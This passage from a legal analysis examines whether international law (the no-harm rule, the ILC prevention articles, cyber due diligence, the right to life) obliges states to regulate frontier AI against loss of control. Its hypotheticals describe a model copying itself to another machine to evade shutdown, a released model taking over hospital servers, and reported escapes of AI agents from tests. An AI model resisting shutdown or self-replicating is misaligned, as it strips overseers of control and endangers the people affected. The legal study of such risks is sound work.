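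How much a state must know about the risk was disputed during the drafting. According to Pemmaraju, the gas disaster at Bhopal in India, where the American company Union Carbide controlled the plant, made developing countries wary of answering for risks that only a foreign multinational understood. A 1989 draft would have bound a state only if it knew of the risk or had the means of knowing. A later version presumed that the state knew unless evidence showed otherwise, which did not satisfy those countries. The final commentary requires that the state knew or should have known that the activity carried a risk of significant harm. A small country that hosts a foreign company's data centre could still make the argument that developing countries made after Bhopal, but the home state of a leading AI developer would find it harder to do so.

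A government cannot excuse itself by saying its own laws gave it no power to act. The Commission draws this rule from the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, which concerned warships that British yards had built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal was not persuaded, and criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral state's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient. The same reasoning would apply to a host state that has passed no AI legislation.

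Under article 5, when a private company runs the activity, the state must create and apply a suitable regulatory framework, including monitoring, but does not have to involve itself in operations.

Article 6 requires the company to obtain the state's permission before it starts, and again before any major change, such as the large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity. This also applies to activities already under way when the state takes on these obligations. If the company breaks the terms, the state must act and, where necessary, withdraw permission. Article 7 requires the state to base any decision to give permission on an assessment of the possible harm to other countries. The company will normally carry out the assessment, but the Commission presumes that the state will designate an authority to evaluate it and will accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions.

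If the assessment shows a risk, article 8 requires the host state to notify the states likely to be affected and give them the technical information behind the assessment. It must then wait up to six months for their response before deciding whether to permit the activity. Article 14 lets the host state withhold industrial secrets and information vital to national security, but it must still co-operate in good faith and supply as much information as it can. According to the commentary, this includes a general description of the risk and the type and extent of harm.

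Any of the states concerned can ask for consultations under article 9. They must look for measures that balance their interests fairly, and article 10 suggests what to weigh:

- the degree of risk, and the means available to reduce it;
- the value of the activity to the host state;
- the cost of prevention, and who will contribute to it;
- whether the company could carry out the activity elsewhere or in another way;
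- the standards that the objecting state applies to comparable activities of its own.

The objecting state has no veto. If the talks fail, the host state may go ahead, but it must still take the objecting state's interests into account.

A state that has not been notified can start the process itself under article 11 if it has reasonable grounds for believing that it is at risk and documents them. If the host state denies that it had to notify, it must give documented reasons and, if the other state is still not satisfied, enter into consultations. During the consultations, the other state can ask the host state to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, to suspend the activity for a reasonable period.

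Articles 16 and 17 require the host state to prepare contingency plans for emergencies, including an early warning system. When an emergency happens, the state must notify the states likely to be affected without delay, by the fastest means it has, and give them the relevant information available.

### How binding the articles are

The International Law Commission's articles on prevention are not a treaty, and the Commission's adoption of them does not by itself bind any state. The Commission drafted them as a framework convention, but the General Assembly only "took note" of them. The Commission's web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them.

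The articles' authority depends on how far they describe custom. The Commission's mandate includes both codification (writing down settled practice) and progressive development (proposing rules where practice is thin), and the articles contain both without marking which is which. Later judgments help distinguish them. Pemmaraju cites a commentator who had described impact assessment as "a progressive trend in international law". After *Pulp Mills* and the Costa Rica and Nicaragua cases, it is safer to call it an obligation, at least for environmental harm. No judgment discussed here similarly supports the six-month waiting period or suspension during consultations, so a lawyer who relies on these has a much weaker case.

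The drafters also disagreed about how specific the duty should be. Some members of the Commission wanted precise obligations with legal sanctions for breach. Several governments replied that due diligence was abstract and could be made concrete only in the circumstances of a particular activity. Many members opposed compulsory dispute settlement. Under article 19, if the states cannot agree on a method of settlement within six months, either can insist on an impartial fact-finding commission, but the other need only consider the fact-finders' report in good faith.

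Lawyers also differ on when a state breaks the rule. Coco and Dias write that a breach arises only once harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate for it. The Court's decisions suggest that a state can breach its procedural duties earlier. Uruguay and Costa Rica both breached theirs without any proof of significant harm to the neighbouring state. So a state that fails to assess a danger can probably be in breach before anyone knows whether the danger was real.

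### What a host state would have to do about frontier AI

It is disputed whether the no-harm rule covers harm that travels through software. If it does, a state that hosts frontier AI developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models) would have duties like these under the cases and articles.

| Duty of the host state | Main basis | How firm the basis is |
|---|---|---|
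| Find out which developers' work could cause significant harm abroad, and keep checking as models change | Article 3; climate opinion | Firm, as part of due diligence |
| Pass rules on testing, containment and shutdown, and inspect to see that developers follow them | Articles 3 and 5; *Pulp Mills* | Firm on the need for rules and enforcement, open on their content |
| Require permission for dangerous training, testing or release, and again after a major change | Article 6 | Weaker: the Court has required control of operators, which need not mean a licence |
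| Have the risk to other countries assessed before giving permission | Article 7; *Pulp Mills*; Costa Rica and Nicaragua | Firm for environmental harm |
| Notify states likely to be affected, and consult them in good faith | Articles 8 and 9; Costa Rica and Nicaragua | Firm for environmental harm once an assessment confirms the risk |
| Stop or restrict the work if the developer breaks its conditions | Article 6 | Fairly firm, since rules without enforcement would not satisfy *Pulp Mills* |
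| Prepare plans for an escape, with contacts in other governments | Article 16 | Weaker as a separate duty, though hard to leave out of due diligence |
| Warn other states at once if a system escapes | Article 17; *Corfu Channel* | Firm where the state knows of the danger |

The cases and articles do not set the content of rules on containment. The Commission treats accepted international standards as the reference point for judging whether a state's measures are suitable. Where a field has few such standards, the host state is freer to choose its measures, and its neighbours find it harder to show that it chose badly.

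### A model that may evade shutdown

Suppose a company in State A reports to its government in March that, in 4 of 300 internal trials, its newest model copied itself to a second machine before engineers could switch it off. All the trials ran on a closed network, and nothing got out. The company thinks the behaviour is unlikely to matter in practice and plans to release the model to customers in forty countries in June.

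Because of the letter, State A now knows about the problem and can no longer argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Before March, it might have argued that it had no reason to suspect this model, though it would have had to show that it was making reasonable efforts to find out what its developers were building. The government should consider the company's reassurance as evidence, but the test is what a properly informed observer would conclude.

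The government next has to decide whether the risk is large enough for the duty to apply. Under article 2, that depends on how likely a released model is to evade shutdown on an open network and then cause harm abroad, and on how bad that harm could be. The figure of 4 in 300 measures only how often the model evaded shutdown in tests. Officials would also need to know what the model could reach, how fast it could spread, and whether anyone could still stop it. If they lack the expertise, due diligence requires them to seek it. They can let the company do most of the testing, but a public authority or another body that the government designates has to check the results.

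Under article 6, State A should not permit the June release until the assessment is complete. Allowing it on schedule would be very hard to defend, since a delay is a small burden compared with trying to recall a model that can copy itself. State A has more choice about the trials already under way, because the Commission lets the state decide whether an existing activity stops while permission is pending. It could let the trials continue on isolated machines with an independent way of cutting the power.

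If the assessment finds a low probability of very serious harm, State A must notify the states likely to be affected. For a pulp mill, that means the country across the river, but a model on the internet could cause harm almost anywhere, and this one has customers waiting in forty countries. Under the commentary, a host state can exchange information that may affect many states through a competent international organisation. If it cannot identify every affected state in advance, it must notify the others when it learns who they are. State A may withhold the details of how the model got round the shutdown command, since they are a trade secret and could enable misuse, but it may not withhold the fact that the model did so.

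State B, one of the forty, asks for consultations and wants the project abandoned. State A must take the objection seriously and explain what precautions it proposes. It can ask whether State B imposes similar limits on its own developers. State B may offer to help pay for further testing. If they cannot agree, State A may authorise the release with whatever safeguards the assessment supports, but its decision must take account of State B's interests. Its duty of care continues as long as the model is in use.

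Whether State A has broken the law depends on what its officials did with the letter. If they ignored it and the released model later took over hospital servers in State B, the breach would be about as clear as such breaches can be, because State A knew of the danger, had time to act and did nothing. If no harm followed, State B could still complain that State A had failed to assess the risk, but judging by *Pulp Mills*, it might win only a declaration that State A had breached its duty.

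If the officials assessed the model properly, imposed sensible conditions and enforced them, State A would not have broken its duty of prevention even if the model escaped. It would still have to warn State B immediately. The Commission dealt separately with whether victims such as State B's hospitals should be compensated in that case, in its 2006 principles on allocating loss.

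## Does that duty reach loss of control?

State A's duties in the last example all depend on the no-harm rule applying to an AI model. A government that wanted to avoid those duties could make five arguments. It could deny that a general duty of due diligence exists, or argue that the no-harm rule covers only environmental harm. If those arguments failed, it could argue that it did not know of the danger, that no harm has happened yet, or that it did what it reasonably could.

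### Is there a general duty of due diligence?

If that duty means being diligent about everything that happens on a state's territory, it probably does not reach loss of control. Neil McDonald argued in *The Role of Due Diligence in International Law* (2019) that diligence exists only as part of another obligation, which lawyers call a primary rule. Kenny (2023), in *Cyber Operations and the Status of Due Diligence Obligations in International Law*, makes the same argument against scholars who claim that states already owe due diligence over cyber operations from their territory.

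Kenny relies mostly on case law. On his reading of *Corfu Channel*, Albania had to warn ships about mines in its waters because ships had a right to pass through peacefully. *Pulp Mills* concerned a river treaty and environmental law. In the 2007 *Bosnian Genocide* judgment, which concerned Serbia's failure to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, the International Court of Justice said that the content of a duty to prevent varies from one legal instrument to another. The court declined to decide whether states have a general duty to stop others from violating international norms.

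The famous statement in *Corfu Channel* that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory against another state's rights has another weakness. According to *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023), which draws on a round table at the think tank Chatham House, Albania had conceded the point, so the judges never heard argument on it.

Kenny also argues that it would be absurd for a general duty of diligence to cover every activity. On some matters, such as preventing a banking collapse that could set off a global financial crisis, states have agreed only to non-binding standards. If the duty were that broad, they would have had a binding obligation on those matters all along without noticing.

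Coco and Dias are among Kenny's main targets, but they agree with more of this than his tone suggests. They too treat due diligence as a standard of conduct that belongs to particular obligations. *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, which they published in 2021 as Coco and de Souza Dias, describes a "patchwork" of such obligations. Kenny quotes them as answering "Perhaps" to the question of whether a general principle exists. He mainly objects that their argument relies mostly on two rules in the patchwork, the *Corfu Channel* principle and the no-harm rule, and that neither extends beyond the fields in which courts have applied it.

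Coco and Dias think a general rule applies to new technology unless states have excluded it, while Kenny thinks it applies only once states have accepted that it does. Kenny asks for too much if he means that every invention needs its own customary rule, since the International Court of Justice did not require one for nuclear weapons. But there the Court was applying the UN Charter's provisions on force, which mention no particular weapon, whereas it has stated the duty to prevent harm mostly in environmental terms. Anyone who wants to extend that duty to loss of control of AI therefore has to show why it covers more than environmental harm.

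The objector is right that there is no free-standing duty of diligence, but this makes little difference. The no-harm rule is itself a primary rule of customary international law, so a lawyer can rely on it without a general duty. It is harder to say how far the no-harm rule extends.

### What governments have said about cyberspace

Government statements about cyber operations are the closest thing to state practice on runaway software. In 2015 and 2021, a UN group of governmental experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. The group called this a voluntary, non-binding norm. The 2021 group included experts from all five permanent members of the Security Council. Kenny reports that a parallel process, open to every state, could not agree on any text about due diligence for its final report.

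Many governments nonetheless consider the duty binding. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* counted more than 25 in 2023, and the African Union took the same position in 2024. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a collection of national statements maintained by a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, lists France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands among them, and Argentina, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States among those that do not consider it binding. The United States says it has not identified the state practice and *opinio juris* that would support a general obligation. Canada writes only of what a state is "expected" to do. New Zealand said in 2020 that it was not yet convinced, but CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports that in 2025 it published an updated statement with more on due diligence.

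For AI, it matters more which states object than how many. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases, the Court required practice that is "extensive and virtually uniform" and that includes the states whose interests are specially affected. The United States is home to OpenAI and several other leading developers, so it is hard to think of a state more specially affected by loss of control.

Some of the reasons for objecting apply poorly to AI, though. Kenny points out that the United States, the United Kingdom and others routinely carry out cyber operations against systems abroad, and he suggests that they want to remain free to do so. But an accident in a private laboratory is not such an operation. Israel argues that in environmental law the state usually has control or oversight of the harmful activity, such as a polluting power plant, while cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised.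 But training a frontier model looks more like the power plant, because it happens in large data centres that belong to known companies and that governments can inspect. Israel's argument is stronger once copies of the model are running on thousands of machines in many countries.

Governments also disagree about what the duty would require. CCDCOE's collection shows the range:

| Statement | What the state must know | What it must do |
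|---|---|---|
| Austria (2024) | It knew or should have known of the activity | Take reasonable measures to prevent the violation and end the activity, without constant monitoring |
| African Union (2024) | It knew or should have known, given its information and resources | Take feasible measures to prevent or halt the act |
| Ireland (2023) | Actual knowledge, or in some cases what it ought to have known | End the operation, and act earlier against an identifiable risk |
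| Norway (2021) | What it knew, or would have learned in the normal course of events | Take reasonably available measures to terminate the operation |
| New Zealand (2020), if the duty exists | Actual knowledge only | Take reasonable steps to end the activity |

Much of this is a duty to stop something already under way. Police can stop a ransomware gang by arresting its members and seizing its servers, but the duty suits loss of control much less well, because by definition the people responsible cannot reliably stop the system. A useful duty would have to apply before the system escapes, and the governments agree least about that. Norway says that there is no legal basis for a general obligation to prevent cyber operations. Ireland accepts a preventive element, but its example is a risk that people "intend" to carry out harmful activities, and nobody in the hospital case intended any harm.

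The UN norm is also hard to apply to loss of control because it refers to internationally wrongful acts, which a private company's runaway agent cannot commit. Some national statements would fit better. The Dutch statement covers activities that use networks in a state's territory as well as activities by people there. Costa Rica says due diligence rules usually apply whatever the "author or source" of the harmful act.

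The International Law Commission may clear up some of this. It took up due diligence in 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister, as special rapporteur. According to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Ridings acknowledges in her first report that the legal character of due diligence is unclear. In a lecture for LCIL, a centre for international law at Cambridge, she discussed the question that divides Kenny from Coco and Dias, which is whether the Court has made it possible to recognise a general customary duty not to harm other states' rights and interests, or whether diligence remains a standard attached to other duties.

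If a state invoked *Corfu Channel* against the United States over an escaped AI system, it would be relying on an application of the rule that the United States does not currently accept. The no-harm rule, which does not require a wrongful act, avoids some of these difficulties but raises another.

### Does the no-harm rule cover harm through software?

The 2001 articles on prevention cover activities that risk significant harm through their "physical consequences". Losing hospital appointment records may well be significant harm, but because the records are data, it is less obvious that the harm is physical.

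Coco and Dias reply that the Commission limited the articles for practical purposes and did not limit customary law. They trace the no-harm rule to disputes about weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda, well before the environment became a global concern. They quote Robert Quentin-Baxter, the Commission's special rapporteur in 1983, who wrote that there was never an intention to confine the topic to ecological questions. They also find examples of non-physical harm in state practice: revenue lost when a boundary was drawn, anxiety about possible nuclear damage, and the cost of relocating a population.

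This evidence is weaker than it looks. In the quoted passage, Quentin-Baxter was still writing about "physical uses of territory", so he extended the topic beyond ecology but not to non-physical activities. Anxiety about nuclear damage is a non-physical loss, but its cause is a physical danger. The source given for the boundary example cites a single judge's separate opinion.

They also cite two treaties as specific versions of the no-harm rule. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union obliges states to keep electrical equipment from disrupting telecommunications in other member states, and a 1936 convention on broadcasting requires states to prevent transmissions that incite war. These treaties show that states can accept duties about harm transmitted by signals. But one could as easily conclude that states wrote them because the general rule did not cover such harm.

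Few governments have helped extend the rule. More than 25 had called cyber due diligence binding by 2023, but *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* found that only two of them, Costa Rica and Norway, relied on the principle of transboundary harm. Norway applies it to hazardous activities "regardless of the nature of the activity". Costa Rica is more careful, describing the duty as customary for physical harm, including non-environmental harm, but saying only that it "also believes" the duty covers non-physical harm caused through information technology.

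Other governments accept non-physical harm under the *Corfu Channel* duty. The Czech Republic mentions serious adverse consequences for medical and healthcare facilities, which is very close to the hospital case. Denmark, however, would exclude inconveniences and minor disruptions.

How much the physical limit matters depends on what the escaped system does. If it shuts down a power grid in winter and people die, the consequences are physical even though software caused them. The host state could argue, though it seems a weak argument, that running a model has no physical effect abroad and that the harm arises only once the software acts through other people's machines. The Sandoz chemicals left Switzerland through the Rhine, and it would be odd to excuse a state because the harmful instruction travelled through a cable instead.

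If the system only copies or deletes records, the neighbour would be asking a court to develop the law by adopting the extension that Costa Rica and Norway support. The hospital case is less clear-cut, because a patient whose treatment came two days late may have suffered physical harm. The neighbour's lawyers should therefore look for such patients before making any argument about databases.

The rule therefore fits the most extreme scenarios better than the minor ones. Human extinction would clearly have physical consequences, but it is much harder to say whether a week of corrupted files would.

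### What must a government know?

The *Bosnian Genocide* judgment contains the Court's clearest statement on when a duty to prevent arises. The duty begins as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk that genocide will be committed. The Court was interpreting the Genocide Convention and warned against treating its decision as a general theory of prevention, so the judgment is only an analogy for AI. The analogy is fairly good on this point, because the no-harm rule also applies as soon as there is a risk.

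A host state would answer that nobody can foresee what an AI agent will do, and Dias conceded in 2025 that this is a problem. In their earlier chapter, however, Coco and Dias argue that unpredictability cannot excuse inaction. They reason that AI is well documented as liable to fail in situations it was not trained for, so a state that allows such uses should know that harm may follow. Their example is a state that lets its companies use facial recognition abroad on ethnic groups whose faces the software was not trained to recognise.

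The example is persuasive because the failure is so specific that anyone who knew what the training data contained could have predicted who would be harmed. Knowing that AI sometimes does unexpected things is much more general. If that were enough, every government would have advance knowledge of every AI accident on its territory, and the knowledge requirement would have no effect. In *Corfu Channel* the Court refused to infer knowledge from control of territory alone, and Austria and the African Union take the same position on cyberspace.

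A government that knows a kind of accident can happen should be obliged to make inquiries, and if it learns that a particular system is dangerous, it should be obliged to act on that knowledge.

After the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 and the public warnings from leaders of AI companies, the first kind of knowledge was hard to deny. Under Norway's test of constructive knowledge, a state should know what it would have learned in the normal course of events. Norway says a state is more likely to have such knowledge if an operation used publicly known, easily detected malware than if it used sophisticated, previously unknown malware. Once a developer has disclosed how its agents got out of a test, a second escape by the same route resembles an operation that used known malware.

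The disclosures are better evidence than the warnings because they describe something that happened to a named company under stated conditions. A chief executive who says that AI could be catastrophic usually identifies no system, date or victim, and a government can point to experts who disagree. Even so, the Commission's commentary requires states to look continually for dangerous activities, and an official who had read the warnings but asked the country's developers no questions could hardly claim to have done that.

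None of this proves that a government knew about a particular model. In the hospital case, the neighbour would want to know what the company had told its regulators, and when. The government's plea of ignorance might succeed if a regulator had asked the right questions and the company had hidden earlier escapes. The plea would be much less convincing if the government had never asked.

Countries that only host servers have a better defence. Suppose the agent copies itself to a data centre in a third country with a small cyber agency. Canada says that a state with limited technical capabilities would probably not be expected to respond to an activity it had failed to detect, though it would have to respond once it knew.

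New Zealand took the view in 2020 that only actual knowledge should count. That standard would shield far more governments from responsibility, but it would also reward them for not looking for risks, which is hard to reconcile with the climate opinion's duty to seek information.

### Can there be a breach before harm occurs?

Loss of control might do damage that no court could repair, so a neighbouring state would want to complain early. Coco and Dias think it has to wait until the event happens, under both the *Corfu Channel* principle and the no-harm rule.

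The view that a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event occurs has good support. Under article 14(3) of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the breach happens when the event occurs. The International Court of Justice applied that rule in *Bosnian Genocide*, holding that a state can breach its duty to prevent genocide only if somebody commits genocide.

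But the duty exists before a government can breach it. A government may learn of a serious risk in March, do nothing, and be in breach only when disaster follows in October. Between those dates, its neighbours can demand that it act but cannot take countermeasures, which are lawful only in response to a wrongful act.

They also argue that a state breaches the no-harm rule only if it has failed to pay compensation. This is harder to accept, because a careless state could then avoid a breach by paying for the damage afterwards, which makes the no-harm rule look like a rule about liability.

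Procedural duties are different. A state that has to assess a danger breaches that duty if it doesn't, whether or not harm follows, as the case about Costa Rica's road showed. Coco and Dias themselves list environmental impact assessment among the obligations that require a specific result.

It is less clear whether a state could be in breach this early over AI. The Court developed these procedural duties in environmental cases, so extending them to software raises the same dispute as the physical limit. Governments' statements on cyberspace give little support for finding a breach this early. Even Costa Rica, which reads the *Corfu Channel* duty broadly, says that a state may breach it when the state fails to take reasonable action "and the harm materializes". The Czech Republic says the obligation is not triggered until the target state suffers serious adverse consequences. Canada would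 apply it slightly earlier, to harmful activities that are "temporally imminent".

A state might also have a duty to maintain certain institutions. Austria says that due diligence includes a minimum governmental infrastructure and capacity. Costa Rica expects basic protective measures, such as cybercrime legislation and a computer emergency team. By analogy, a country that hosts frontier AI developers but has nobody able to inspect them might already be in breach. Neither government has said this about AI. A host state could reply that weak institutions are only evidence of carelessness and matter legally only once harm occurs.

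A neighbouring state that wanted to bring a claim before any AI escaped would do best to choose a case about physical danger in which the host state had been warned but had never assessed the risk. It should base its claim on the missing assessment, because a claim that the host state had already failed to prevent harm would probably be premature.

### Are reasonable efforts enough when nobody knows what works?

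Even if the host state loses all of these arguments, it can still claim that it took reasonable care and the agent escaped anyway. This is the ordinary defence to an obligation of conduct. It is unusually strong here because there is no agreed technical standard for containing a highly capable agent or for proving that it will accept a shutdown command, and a state can hardly be at fault for failing to require a safeguard that does not yet exist.

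Whether the defence succeeds depends on when one judges the state's conduct. UNIDIR finds two preconditions in *Corfu Channel*: the state must know of the potential harm, and there must be a real possibility that reasonable action could prevent or reduce it. Once an agent has copied itself across several countries, the second may not be met. But before the test began, the state could have postponed it or required the company to run it on isolated machines, and losing control later does not excuse a failure to do so.

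A government that did nothing also cannot escape responsibility by arguing that nothing would have worked. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the Court held that this argument is irrelevant to the breach, partly because several states acting together might have succeeded where one would have failed. Causation did matter to the remedy. The Court could not find that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had acted lawfully, so it awarded no compensation for the failure to prevent it. The hospitals' government could likewise prove that the host state should have inspected the test, yet recover nothing because nobody could show that an inspector would have found the flaw.

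It is harder to judge a government that took some precautions, but not enough. Austria applies the "good government" standard to cyberspace, and a court could use that standard even where engineers have not agreed on technical standards. A government that never asked about containment, or gave no official the power to halt a test, would fall short on almost any view.

States agree on little above that level. Austria says that a state must at a minimum inform the injured state of the harmful activity. Italy says that the state of origin should share relevant information, but that no general international obligation requires it to. Governments that disagree on whether a state must share information are unlikely to agree on how it should supervise the training of a frontier model.

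Coco and Dias try to supply the missing content by proposing impact assessments from conception to deployment, which would check the training data, the likelihood of malfunction and the system's behaviour in unforeseen circumstances. If a state cannot understand how an AI system it builds or buys reaches its decisions, they write, it should avoid machine learning and perhaps return to symbolic algorithms, whose workings programmers can verify more easily. This advice could be defended as good practice, but it does not accurately describe customary international law, because governments that use large language models do not behave as though the law required them to follow it.

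Kenny's criticism is more damaging here than it was on the existence of the duty. He warns that a vague standard lets powerful states decide for themselves what diligence is due. He also argues that the more specific the measures a scholar prescribes, the harder it is to claim that they follow from interpreting existing law. Both problems arise for AI. "Take all appropriate measures" is a legal standard, but it gives State A's officials little guidance on how to treat a model that sometimes evades shutdown. "Test it only on a machine with no network connection and a manual power switch" would be much more useful to them, but no decision discussed here has required it.

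One could argue that if no safeguard is reliable, reasonable care means not running the test. The Court's approach to due diligence gives this argument some support, because it requires more care when the possible harm is more severe. But the 2001 articles let a state authorise a dangerous activity, and they set no threshold above which a danger is too great to permit. If a host state followed every procedure and imposed the best safeguards available, it could allow a test that it knew might go wrong, and it would probably have complied with its duty even if the test did go wrong.

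A neighbouring state that wanted to hold a host state responsible, ideally before anything went wrong, would find the five conditions in this state:

| Condition | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A primary rule supplies the duty | Settled | The no-harm rule is custom, so the claim does not need a free-standing duty of diligence |
| The rule covers harm done through software | Contested | The argument is good for physical harm, but only a few governments have extended the rule to purely digital harm |
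| The host state knew or should have known of the risk | Contested | The general risk is hard to deny after the events of 2026, but governments disagree on whether constructive knowledge is enough, and knowledge of a particular system depends on the facts |
| The state can be in breach before harm occurs | Contested | Failure to assess or notify can be a breach in environmental cases, but a breach of the duty to prevent requires the event itself |
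| An agreed standard separates reasonable efforts from inadequate ones | Unmet | No technical standard for containment or shutdown has general acceptance among states |

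## Does the right to life oblige states to act before any harm occurs?

The no-harm rule protects states, so the hospitals' patients cannot invoke it themselves. Their government may have to wait for damage before it can complain that the host state failed to prevent it. Human rights law may avoid both problems, because states owe human rights duties to people, including their own residents, and can sometimes violate those duties before anyone dies. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) use human rights law to argue that states are already legally obliged to regulate AI development.

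### From a risk of extinction to a duty to regulate

Druzin and colleagues start from the danger of losing control of AI. A system more intelligent than its makers might resist being switched off, or copy itself across the internet so that shutting down one machine would not stop it. They accept that experts disagree about how likely this is. They claim only that the risk of human extinction is not zero, and that people may get just one chance to prevent it.

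Druzin and colleagues base a duty to act on the precautionary principle, the idea that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. They consider it a general principle of international law, and so binding on every state. The right to life forbids states to kill people arbitrarily and also requires them to protect people from threats created by others, including private companies. Druzin and colleagues read precaution into this duty to protect, so that it covers grave threats whose probability is unknown. They conclude that states must regulate AI development now, whether the developer is a ministry or a company.

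Human rights law also has a practical advantage. Someone with a claim based on precaution alone might find no international court with jurisdiction to hear it. Human rights courts and monitoring bodies already hear complaints, and climate campaigners have used them to test what precaution requires.

Druzin and colleagues' premise that the risk is "not zero" is weak, because hardly any risk is zero. Courts that apply precaution ask for more. In its 2011 opinion on deep-seabed mining, the Seabed Disputes Chamber referred to "plausible indications of potential risks", and the European Union's highest court has referred to "serious scientific information". Druzin and colleagues have evidence that might meet those tests. In a 2022 survey, over a third of AI researchers said that AI could trigger a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. (They say the same respondents put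 the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, but their footnote suggests that this figure comes from a different survey.) Their case would be stronger if they argued that the risk is plausible and dropped the point about zero.

### Is precaution part of general international law?

The best-known version of the principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference on the environment in 1992. The declaration states that if the environment faces serious or irreversible damage, scientific uncertainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". A year earlier, Vanuatu's ambassador had said that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof of climate change because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

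Human extinction caused by AI is not environmental degradation, so Druzin and colleagues have to show that the precautionary principle applies more widely. They cite treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, and a leading textbook that supports a role for precaution outside environmental law. They also argue that the principle has always been about protecting people, since the Rio Declaration places human beings at the centre of its concerns.

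They acknowledge the authorities against them. In 1998 the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) said that the precautionary principle, at least outside environmental law, "still awaits authoritative formulation". In 2006 a WTO panel found that no international court had yet recognised it as a principle of general or customary law. The Seabed Disputes Chamber saw only a "trend" towards making it customary law. Arie Trouwborst, a legal scholar, thinks that precaution obliges states to act against serious environmental threats, but that in general international law it applies only to the environment.

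In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states must apply the precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases. In 2025 the International Court of Justice treated precaution as an element of due diligence in its climate opinion. These opinions strengthen the legal status of precaution, but they do little to extend it to AI because both concern the environment.

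Lawyers also disagree about whether precaution requires states to act or merely allows them to. Many of the authorities from outside environmental law only allow states to act. In the trade disputes that Druzin and colleagues cite, governments had restricted asbestos and hormone-treated meat, and the Appellate Body accepted that a government may rely on a respected minority of scientists. A government that restricted a dangerous AI model could use those rulings to defend itself against a trade complaint, but nobody could use them to make an unwilling government impose restrictions. EU courts do treat precaution as a duty to protect public health, but they apply EU law, which binds only the EU and its members.

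Druzin and colleagues want to go further and require developers to prove that a model is safe before they sell it. They concede that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice declined to read such a reversal into the river treaty at issue.

John McGinnis, a law professor, objects that regulating AI against extinction would sacrifice certain benefits to guard against a speculative harm. Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio Declaration refers to "cost-effective" measures, which means the cheapest way to achieve a goal and doesn't require the goal itself to pass a cost-benefit test. They also cite Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, who accepts a large margin of safety where a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability. This is a good answer to the claim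 that precaution is irrational, but Sunstein was recommending a policy, not describing international law.

Precaution therefore probably does not yet oblige states to regulate AI under general international law. This does not defeat the argument, because the duty to protect life has its own test, which is whether the threat was reasonably foreseeable.

### What the Human Rights Committee wrote

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty from 1966, says in article 6 that the right to life "shall be protected by law". A committee of independent experts monitors the treaty and publishes general comments on what it means. These comments do not bind states, though the International Court of Justice gives the Committee's interpretations great weight. Druzin and colleagues rely most on the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, which the Committee adopted in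 2018. Its most relevant paragraphs are these:

- Under paragraph 7, states must use due diligence to protect lives from people and entities whose conduct is not attributable to the state. The duty extends to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and a state may violate it even if nobody dies.
- Paragraph 18 requires states to adopt laws or other measures against such threats, including threats from private entities.
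- Paragraph 21 limits the duty to reasonable measures that do not place "disproportionate burdens" on the state.
- Paragraph 22 covers activities in a state's territory that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the right to life of people elsewhere. It includes the activities of companies based there.
- Under paragraph 62, which deals with the environment, states should "pay due regard to the precautionary approach".

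The Committee did not discuss AI systems that escape control. It came closest in paragraph 65, where it said that states should not develop autonomous weapons unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life. Druzin and colleagues want this kind of burden of proof for AI in general, but the Committee proposed it only for these weapons. In paragraph 26, which is also relevant to the hospital case, the Committee called on states to develop contingency plans, where necessary, for "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services".

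Druzin and colleagues argue that the duty to protect life applies even when no human directs the threat. The Committee lists life-threatening diseases among the dangers that states should address, and in *Budayeva v. Russia*, a case about mudslides, the European Court of Human Rights held that the duty also covers natural disasters. Druzin and colleagues reason that states must therefore also protect people from a "rogue AI system".

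This reading is sound, though the argument depends on it less than it seems to. Before an escape, the threat comes from the company building or testing the system, and paragraph 18 expressly covers companies. The comparison with mudslides becomes useful once the system has escaped and the company can no longer do anything about it. The state would then still owe people what it owes them in a flood, such as warnings and emergency services.

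### How foreseeable must the threat be?

In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights set a demanding test, requiring that the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified individual. A year earlier, in a case about access to a court rather than the right to life, people living near a Swiss nuclear power station lost a challenge to the renewal of its licence because they could not show a specific and imminent danger to themselves. An opponent of a frontier model would find such tests at least as hard to meet.

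Druzin and colleagues consider this approach too narrow for large and uncertain dangers. They quote Yuval Shany, the lead author of General Comment 36, who said that states must deal with the causes of a violation, because acting at the last minute would be like "closing the stable door after the horse has bolted". They also cite a line of European cases on dangerous activities, which require a state to regulate a hazard such as a rubbish tip or a reservoir without waiting for a threat to a particular person.

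Those cases are the best support for their view, because they concern regulation in advance and protect the public at large. But the judges were ruling after the harm had occurred. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, a methane explosion at the tip had already killed people, and an expert report had warned of that danger two years before. A judge with such a report can easily say that the authorities should have acted, but nobody has a comparable report on how AI would cause human extinction.

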